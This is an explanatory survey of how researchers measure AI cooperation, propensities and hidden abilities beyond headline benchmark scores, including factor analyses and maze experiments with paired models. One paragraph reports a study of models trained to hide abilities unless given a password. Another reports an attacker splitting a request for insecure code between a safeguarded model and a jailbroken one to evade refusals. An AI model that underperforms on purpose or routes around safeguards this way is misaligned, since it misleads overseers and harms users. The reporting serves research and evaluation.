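# Measuring cooperation, trust and other abilities of AI models that headline benchmark scores do not reveal

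## Headline scores, hidden abilities and what cooperation means

People usually compare artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by their results on benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The marks yield a headline score, either a single number or a rank, which a model usually earns working alone. A smaller line of research studies abilities that this score may not reflect, such as working with a partner, choosing to help, keeping to an agreement, or learning whom to trust. This research takes most of its concepts from psychological testing and from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

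### What a benchmark measures

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. The word problems matter only as evidence about reasoning. The degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure is its construct validity.

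Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, the latest from 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used it for all of their scoring. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most of the rest, readers cannot tell whether a gap of a point or two between models is due to chance. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity.

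Scoring answers by exact match with an answer key works well for arithmetic but poorly for cooperation, because whether a move is good depends on what the partner does. A key written in advance cannot account for that unless the tester also fixes the partner's behaviour.

### Two meanings of "latent"

Researchers call an ability latent in two senses. In the statistical sense, a latent ability is a quantity that testers don't observe directly but infer from many observations. The simplest version, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is the latent factor model, in which a few unobserved constructs give rise to a larger number of observed scores, each with its own error. Scores on tests of the same construct should then correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. If scores on MATH, a set of mathematics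 problems, correlated no more strongly with scores on the much harder FrontierMath than with scores on history trivia, there would be little reason to speak of a mathematical ability rather than a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models.

Item response theory, which psychologists use for human exams, takes a similar approach question by question. A common form gives the chance of a correct answer as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and about 88% when a = 1 and ability is two units above difficulty.

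In the other sense, which is closer to ordinary speech, a hidden ability is one that a model has but does not show by default. Greenblatt (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to display certain abilities only when a password appeared in the prompt, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored the abilities without the password, though this method may be unreliable where nobody can supply good demonstrations. The experiment shows that a model can score low despite having a strong ability, but it does not measure how often this happens in other models, because the experimenters hid the abilities deliberately.

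That also matters for the statistical sense of ability, because any estimate of θ comes from what a model did under a particular prompt. A low estimate may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the prompt didn't elicit it.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model may also be able to do something and simply not do it. A neighbour who speaks fluent Portuguese, for example, has the capability to translate a letter for you. Whether she offers when she sees you struggling with it depends on her propensity, which is what she tends to do when she has several options.

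*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that can be excellent at assigning staff to tasks and still produce poor rosters. The system favours one gender or age group when it hands out responsibility, and more practice at scheduling would not fix that bias.

They also argue that capability and propensity need different mathematics, because more capability never hurts, whereas a propensity can do harm when it is too strong or too weak. Their model therefore gives each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u instead of a single difficulty. Up to a scaling factor, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), which is high only when the propensity θ lies between the limits. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a one-in-two chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500.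 On average these options pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the chance of $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10, so only someone in between picks the $30 bet, which is the best. As u goes to infinity, the second term becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary ability curve, so capability is the special case with no upper limit.

To test this, the experimenters used prompts to push models from six families towards one end or the other of four propensities, including risk aversion. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. However, inducing propensities through prompts is quite different from measuring the ones a model has without such prompting.

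Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since written scales and test questions for 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They define cooperativeness as the tendency to prefer joint outcomes. Competitiveness, the tendency to prefer relative advantage, has a separate scale, since a good player in a team sport is high on both. Altruism, valuing what others gain, also has its own scale. Their evidence so far concerns the questions, and they have not yet reported any AI system's cooperativeness. When a second AI model rated the questions without seeing the intended ratings, it gave exactly the intended range for 30.5% of them and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

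### Coordination and cooperation

Driving involves both coordination and cooperation. Coordination means fitting actions or information together when the parties want the same outcome. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, and neither cares whether they keep left or right, as long as they both do the same. Letting a stranger merge into your lane in heavy traffic is cooperation, because you lose a few seconds to help someone you will probably never meet again.

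AI agents that are competent alone can fail to coordinate even when their goals don't conflict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the other side. Together, the two specialised copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experimenters deliberately chose conflicting rules, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen on real roads. But each copy followed its own rules correctly and would have passed a test on its own.

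In many situations, people have to coordinate but disagree about how. In a standard example, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they both go to Bach, the first friend gets a payoff of 2 and the second gets 1. If they both go to Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed. If they go separately, both get 0.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out much of the field's agenda, treats problems of cooperation as those in which agents seek ways to improve their joint welfare. It places situations on a range from pure common interest, through mixed motives, to pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Only pure conflict, which is rare, leaves no room for cooperation. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes, the overwhelming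 majority contain some common interest.

The mixed cases include the social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example in which an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This benefits the user if few others have such an assistant, but if everyone has one, nobody can get a table.

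The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* argues that the most cooperative agent is not the one that always gives way, because others can exploit an agent that always cooperates and few people would deploy one. In *Cooperative Agents*, the foundation, which funds research in the field, suggests that most users would rather have an assistant that negotiates good deals for them than one that always puts the common good first. It also concedes that nobody has settled on a formal definition of a cooperative agent. A test that simply counts cooperative moves would give its highest score to an agent that always gives way.

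Skill at cooperating is not good in itself. Dafoe and colleagues break it into understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions such as norms and laws. An agent that understands what its partner wants can use that knowledge to help or manipulate the partner, and one that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. Successful cooperation may also harm outsiders. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, at motorists' expense. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted in ways that amounted to collusion.

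### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists study social dilemmas through a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect (look after themselves) without seeing the other's choice. In the version below, the first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row and the second to the player choosing the column.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
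|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns Row one more point either way, so it is a dominant choice, and Row need not guess what Column will do. Column is in the same position. If both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1.

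Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Both players would go from 1 to 2, but neither can bring this about alone.

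The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) finds the same structure in an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Two neighbours have corn that ripens a day apart. Each would benefit from the other's help with the harvest, but whoever helps first has no assurance that the other will help in return, so both work alone and lose their harvests.

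### What changes when the players meet again

Hume's farmers would have more reason to help if they expected to be neighbours next year. Suppose that after each round there is a probability d that the game continues, and that both players follow a harsh rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating expects

2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d).

A player who defects now gets 3 once, and 1 in every later round:

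3 + d + d² + … = 3 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2d, or d ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains one extra point now but loses one point in every later round, so for cooperation to be worthwhile, players must expect at least one more round on average. At d = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 points and defecting 12. At d = 0.25, cooperating is worth about 2.7 and defecting about 3.3.

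This makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of d, because neither gains by cooperating alone. The threshold of 1/2 also assumes the player is confident that the partner follows the harsh rule. If the player thinks the partner is equally likely to follow that rule or to always defect, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2/3.

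Experiments with people show that this uncertainty matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people and found high cooperation only where the payoffs and the chance of continuing made it robust to doubt about the partner. The chance of continuing also had a much larger effect on experienced players. In a game with a somewhat smaller temptation to defect than the one above, raising that chance from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increased the estimated rate of cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in a person's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. An experiment that stopped after one game would therefore have found that the prospect of meeting again had little effect.

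This argument fails when the players know which round is the last. If both know there will be exactly ten rounds, a purely self-interested player defects in the tenth because no rounds follow it. Both can foresee this, so good behaviour in the ninth round earns nothing in the tenth, and they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

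People seldom play that way from the start. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that players settle into cooperating up to some threshold round, and that with experience the first defection comes earlier, as the theory predicts. The full argument also requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a slight suspicion that the partner may be playing Tit for Tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) can be enough to support cooperation until near the end. So telling a model how many rounds remain changes what a self-interested player ought to do, and a defection in the last round is weak evidence of an uncooperative character.

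### Agents that meet, and tests that keep them apart

Cooperation mattered little for AI models while each one answered one person at a time. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues reported that groups of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. They expected agents to be used next as personal assistants and in critical infrastructure. Different companies build these agents and different people instruct them, so the agents' interests will only partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues also observed that developers still build and test agents in isolation.

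Models that perform well individually can still produce bad results together. In a single round of the game above, an assistant that faithfully serves its user will defect, and two such assistants leave each user with 1 when they could have had 2. Testing models individually can also miss safety risks. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which individual models, asked for code with security holes, succeeded less than 3% of the time. When an attacker split the work between Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards had been broken, the success rate was 43%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the method does not depend on their age.

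Some of the reasons for testing AI models individually are practical. Researchers are still working out which interactions between models could cause harm and therefore need testing. Rival developers would also have to coordinate their safety testing, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to make that harder.

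## What statistical studies of benchmark scores show

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers study this pattern with methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. They put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and look for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences between the models.

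### How the methods work

The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 65 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 40 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 60 | 35 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| F | 80 | 80 | 70 | 65 |

The maths, coding and science tests rank the six models in nearly the same order. Each pair of these tests has a correlation of 0.886, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Principal component analysis (PCA) turns this overlap into a percentage. For the three tests it goes as follows:

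1. Rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 1. The total variance of the three tests is then 3.
2. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. These tests overlap equally, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3 or about 0.58. This sum is the first principal component. Model F scores 2.2 on it and model A scores −2.2.
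3. Divide the component's variance by the total. Its variance is 1 + 2 × 0.886 = 2.77, and 2.77/3 is 92%.
4. Find the next weighted sum that varies most while having no correlation with the first, and so on. The two remaining components take about 4% each.

Factor analysis fits the latent factor model described earlier. With a single factor, each rescaled score is a loading (a fixed number for that test) times the factor, plus a part specific to that test. Two tests correlate only because both depend on the factor, so their correlation equals the product of their loadings. In the example, loadings of √0.886, or about 0.94, fit exactly. The factor accounts for 88.6% of the variance, a little less than the 92% from PCA, because a principal component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not quite comparable.

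Adding the negotiation test lowers the first component's share of the variance from 92% to 69%, although no model has changed. The weakest and strongest models do well on negotiation and the middle ones do badly, so its correlation with each of the other tests is exactly 0. The first component therefore stays the same and gives negotiation no weight, but the fourth test raises the total variance from 3 to 4. Removing the weakest models also lowers the share. On the original three tests, it is 82% for the four strongest models alone, because they differ less in overall ability and their scores on the tests are less correlated.

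### One large dimension

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which by mid-2026 combined 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind an earlier version with 39 benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance and gave the benchmarks similar positive weights. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave high weights to tests of agents that operate computers or do office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were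 all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI has also compared its benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests order the models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a coding test and a maths test order the models almost as similarly as two coding tests do. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks used to calculate it, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so it is a poor guide to how models rank on some of them.

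Other analyses have found larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both use scores from Artificial Analysis, a public leaderboard. Zhu uses a snapshot from July 2026 and counts each setting of a model's reasoning effort as a separate configuration. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses scores on five well-known benchmarks for models released up to 2025. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers tests in which models act as agents.

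| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | from 2023 onwards | PCA | about 50% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 | 54 | PCA | 74% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | PCA | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |

For comparison, the first component of human cognitive tests typically explains 40–60% of the variance, according to Krakauer. The figures in the table don't show that AI models have more general intelligence than people, because the highest comes from the fewest tests and all five depend on which models were included.

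### Why the share moves

Much of the agreement between tests arises because models have improved over time. A 2019 model does badly on nearly every test and a 2025 model does well, so any two tests that include both will correlate. Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete and cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that benchmarks can rank the models differently.

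To remove this effect, Krakauer predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed what was left over. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so there may have been no real drop. Zhu points out that adjusting for date also removes real progress, since later models are better partly because of better data and training.

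Krakauer argues that the general factor has begun to break up. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance in scores among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers started releasing models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. Zhu's later and much larger sample still has one dominant dimension, which counts against a general break-up, although the tests were different.

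Even the number of dimensions depends on the choice of method. Zhu, like Haznitrama and colleagues, used parallel analysis, which keeps only dimensions larger than those found in random data of the same shape. Both studies kept one dimension. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight. They used a looser rule, which keeps any dimension that accounts for more variance than a single task, and a target of 85% of the total variance. Their models and tasks also differed from those in the other two studies, so the rule may not fully explain the different results.

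### "Deep" or "contingent"

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce one large dimension in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each must be improved separately. Developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

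The difference matters a lot for cooperation. In a deep world, a model with a higher headline score should also be better at working out what a partner wants and fitting its plans to theirs. In a contingent world, models get better at this only if a developer works on it. In either world, the general dimension does not determine whether the model will choose to help, which is a question of propensity.

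Psychologists have had the same argument about people for over a century. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that one general intelligence explains the correlations between people's scores on different tests. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations would also arise if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests. Krakauer therefore distinguishes a statistical general factor, which summarises scores, from a causal one, which would explain them, and principal component analysis (PCA) can find only the statistical kind.

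Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests that a better test would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions that were not in the models' training data, and see whether the scores follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what is in that data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also tend to attract attention, which would distort any collection of unusual tests.

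Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) described the question as still open in August 2026 but gave some evidence. Models had improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch keeps secret and on which developers are unlikely to have trained them. In a test of rebuilding software from scratch, models did nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes another attempt, which uses an obscure board game. A model plays the game ten times, keeping notes, and only its last two games count. In early experiments, scores stayed roughly flat over repeated play and well below an expert human's. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra no longer fit this pattern, and frontier models were averaging above the median human player. Rapid improvement at a game that few people play fits the deep explanation better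 than the contingent one. But the game is also a long task with many steps, and developers have worked hard on such tasks, so the improvement could come from that work.

Haznitrama and colleagues report a contrasting result. They gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. But a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes, correlated on its own at only 0.09 with that average. With so few models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a reasoning test can be almost unrelated to the general dimension.

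### The case for one number

A single number is useful whatever explains the general dimension. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. It applies the S-shaped curve of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A benchmark separates models only in the middle of its curve, because models far below its difficulty all score near 0 and models far above it all score near 100. Many models have taken more than one benchmark, so the method can link the benchmarks and compare models that never took the same test.

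Combining existing benchmark scores into a single scale requires no new tests. The original version used data from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The scale outlasts any single benchmark, which makes changes in the pace of progress easier to see. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of that pace within two to three months. They admit that describing a model by one number is over-simplified.

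The strongest argument for a single overall score is that it predicts scores on other benchmarks. Zhu took four benchmarks meant to represent paid work, such as GDPval, and predicted the scores on each from the other eleven benchmarks in the set. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the predicted benchmark's scores.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) analyzed 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks the models had in common. A model's scores on five chosen benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from before each model's release, plus five of the model's own scores, and the median error was 4.83 points. Someone choosing a model for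 work that resembles these benchmarks would lose little by checking only a few scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against concluding that the other benchmarks are unnecessary. Running a test can show where a model fails, and developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure. Both their study and Zhu's predict scores on some benchmarks from scores on others, so neither can show how well a headline score would predict something unlike any of the benchmarks.

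### Several axes, and abilities behind the scores

The obvious way to improve on a single score is to use several. In item response theory, this can be done by replacing the single ability in the curve with a weighted sum of abilities, so that a maths test might depend mostly on one and a coding test on another. Epoch AI takes a simpler approach and publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering.

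Measuring models on several axes can show differences that an overall rating hides. Maimon and colleagues compared two models with almost the same rating (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found quite different profiles across the eight skills. When Zhu used three factors instead of the plain average to predict results on the hidden work benchmarks, the explained variance rose only from 77% to 81%. The linear methods, which fitted best, showed this gain, but methods based on decision trees predicted better with the single index.

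One of the axes along which scores vary may reflect the harness, the software that gives an agent tools and instructions, rather than the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports that when both the model and the harness vary, two components capture 77% of the variance, one for the model's capability and the other for the effect of the harness.

Finding more factors in benchmark scores does not by itself separate an ability from the scores used to measure it. In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns suspected that the general factor was largely a measure of model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of 19 sets of reasoning problems, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to score higher on it. Kearns then built a statistical model, the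 "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its scores through an S-shaped curve. Each score also has its own error. This analysis produced two factors instead of one dominant factor, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

The S-shaped curve probably explains most of this split, although the thesis attributes the split to separating size from ability. A version with the curve and no role for size gave nearly the same result, 41% and 37%. The split did not appear when Zhu applied a similar transformation to newer models; the first factor's share rose to 92%. Kearns's model predicted scores on hidden problem sets with a lower average error than principal components did, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

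### What the tests leave out

All of these methods use only the columns in the table. If the invented table had no negotiation column, no calculation on the other three could reveal that models C and D negotiate badly. Collecting more questions doesn't necessarily help. Federiakin (2025) observes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that benchmark designers seem to rely on having enough questions to cover every aspect of an ability, but that even a huge set can systematically miss some aspects.

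Public leaderboards mostly do not measure cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, looked for tests involving several agents among the hundreds of benchmarks on leaderboards such as Artificial Analysis, LLM Stats and Vellum. As of April 2026 they had identified only two: Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and a group of knowledge benchmarks on finance. Even this count may be too high, because knowing about finance does not require dealing with another party.

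Zhu and Haznitrama and colleagues also got their scores from Artificial Analysis. The general factor they found therefore summarizes tests that models mostly take alone. It could predict cooperation well, but these data can't show whether it does.

The count may have changed since April, because the collections grow quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that Epoch AI had started tracking 22 more benchmarks within about two months. The first nine covered agentic work, cybersecurity, algorithm engineering, forecasting and physics.

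Maimon and colleagues included tasks about social matters, and one of their eight factors was "social and ethical judgment", as expected if factors appear only when the tests cover them. But their tasks consist of classifying or writing text, and a model that gives good answers about fairness may still treat a partner badly.

One of the four work benchmarks in Zhu's data, τ²-Bench, tests a model on helping a simulated customer when both can act on the same system. It was the only one of the four that stood apart when Zhu grouped the tests by similarity, and the only one for which the gain from using several factors could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence that tests with a second party may measure something different. τ²-Bench also correlated positively with every other benchmark, and a single test can't show whether the simulated customer explains these differences.

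Anyone designing a cooperation benchmark could apply two checks that Zhu proposes for new tests. The first is to remove the effect of release date from all the scores and see whether the new test separates from the general factor. The second is to hide the new test's scores and see whether several factors drawn from the other benchmarks predict them better than the plain average of those benchmarks does. A test that fails both checks measures only general progress.

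The second check works only if the table already contains related tests, and for cooperation it contains almost none. When related tests are missing, Zhu says, a new benchmark needs a criterion from outside the table. In the invented example, the negotiation column's zero correlation with the other tests could mean that negotiating is a separate skill or that the scores are noise. Finding out would require repeating the test to see whether the same models do well again, and then comparing the results with how the models negotiate in practice.

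## Experiments comparing a model working alone with the same model in a pair

Experimenters can test directly whether working with a partner takes an ability that solo tests miss by giving the same task to one model and to two copies of it. They choose a task that the model can solve alone, split the information between the two copies, and let them talk. Each copy could solve the task if it had all the information, so if the pair does worse than one copy alone, the cause is probably difficulty working together.

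### Measuring the loss

The loss is the solo score minus the pair score, and the relative loss is that difference divided by the solo score. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that scores 0.90 alone and 0.63 with a copy of itself loses 0.27, or 30% of its solo score. A weaker model that drops from 0.50 to 0.30 loses only 0.20, but that is 40% of its solo score, so the two measures can rank models differently.

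Unlike a solo model with the full problem, a pair must combine two incomplete views and communicate. Giving both views to one model separates the effects of these two tasks. If the first model in the example scores 0.84 with both views, then combining them lowers its score by 0.06 and working with a partner lowers it by another 0.21.

The comparison favours the solo model because the second copy has no information that the solo model lacks. A perfect solo player could never do worse than a pair, but real models make mistakes that a partner can catch, so the pair sometimes does better and the measured loss is negative.

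### Two copies in a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on mazes. Each maze was a 6-by-6 grid with a wall density of 30%, and the shortest route took seven to nine steps on average. In the paired test, two copies of the same model each received a map with question marks over about half the cells, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies could make only one move at a time and had to agree on each move before it counted. Otherwise they could talk however they liked, for up to 50 turns.

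Another model, GPT-4.1, read each transcript and extracted the agreed route. A program then compared the route with the real maze under many coordinate systems, so that a pair would not fail just for numbering the cells in an unusual way. The score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step maze scores 0.75, and a pair that ends further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

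Alone with the full map, about half the models solved nearly every maze. About a third of the models did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps alone. With a copy as a partner, nearly all did worse than they had alone, and Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap. These are some of the results for identical pairs:

| Model | Average score with a copy of itself | Mazes fully solved |
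|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4% |

GPT-5 did almost as well in a pair as it did alone. Its few recorded failures came from a way of writing coordinates that the grading program didn't recognise. Claude Sonnet 4's score is probably too low, because its copies sometimes split up to explore separately and the program counted that as a failure.

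The losses were especially severe in distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model at lower cost. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are both distilled, and in pairs they scored less than half as much as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Davidson and colleagues suggest that distillation may remove more than rarely used knowledge. But distilled models are also smaller, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of distillation and size. The best evidence on this comes from a single model, Grok 3 mini, which is small but reportedly not distilled, and which did far better than the larger Grok 3.

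Conversation length, the turn limit and grading errors probably explain little of the gap. The conversations were short enough for these models to handle, typically 20 to 40 messages, and failures rarely came from running out of turns. Regrading a sample with two other models barely changed the averages. The rule about moves is a more plausible explanation. A solo model wrote out its whole route and could then revise it, whereas a pair carried out each move as soon as both copies agreed. Some of the loss may therefore come from committing to moves early, which the solo test didn't require.

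### Grounding and the opening message

In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 both used pairs of numbers to identify cells of the maze. The first copy put the row first but didn't say so, while the second put the column first. When the first said that (1,2) was open, the second would have looked at a different cell, which was a wall on its own map. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same cells under either system, so the misunderstanding wasn't apparent at the outset. The first copy had also made the simple mistake of reporting a cell as open when its map didn't show what was there.

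Researchers who study conversation use the term grounding for establishing that both parties understand what they say in the same way, which prevents such mix-ups. In the maze, the copies have to ground how the cells are numbered, the start and goal, and what counts as agreeing to a move. The reasoning model o3 tended to do much of this in its first message, where it set out a coordinate system, gave its position, asked for the information it lacked and proposed a next step. Although GPT-4.1-mini could also solve mazes alone, it explained only what the symbols on the map meant.

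To see whether this was a general pattern, Davidson and colleagues examined 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings of models. They scored each conversation for grounding, using signs such as whether both models shared their maps and how early they merged them. Pairings with more grounding got better results (a correlation of 0.69). Conversations in which the models planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for the rest, but planning ahead seemed to help only when the models had grounded their maps first. Stronger models do more grounding and planning. The analysis adjusted for strength, but it can't rule out that other differences between models explain the results.

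Changing who speaks first is a better test because the two models stay the same. When o3 opened a conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77, but when GPT-4.1-mini opened, they averaged 0.62, even though o3 could still veto every bad move. In a typical case, o3 partly copied the weaker model's style and looked only a step or so ahead. Neither order matched the 0.88 that o3 achieved with a copy of itself.

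Davidson and colleagues then tried what they call relay inference. A strong model opens the conversation with a weak one, and after a few turns a second copy of the weak model replaces the strong model. They report that this closed much of the gap, and that even one opening message from o3 helped substantially. When o3 sent that message it had seen only its own half of the maze, so it could not have given its partner the solution. Swapping the strong model in after two weak models had started talking helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer they had talked.

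The weak models therefore had some ability to work in a pair that they didn't show by default, which is the second sense of "latent" described earlier. It is less clear what brought this ability out. Some of the gain may have come simply from having more of the map in the conversation, since an opening message from o3 could include its half of the map as well as a coordinate system, and many of the smaller models tended not to share their maps at all.

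### The collaboration tax

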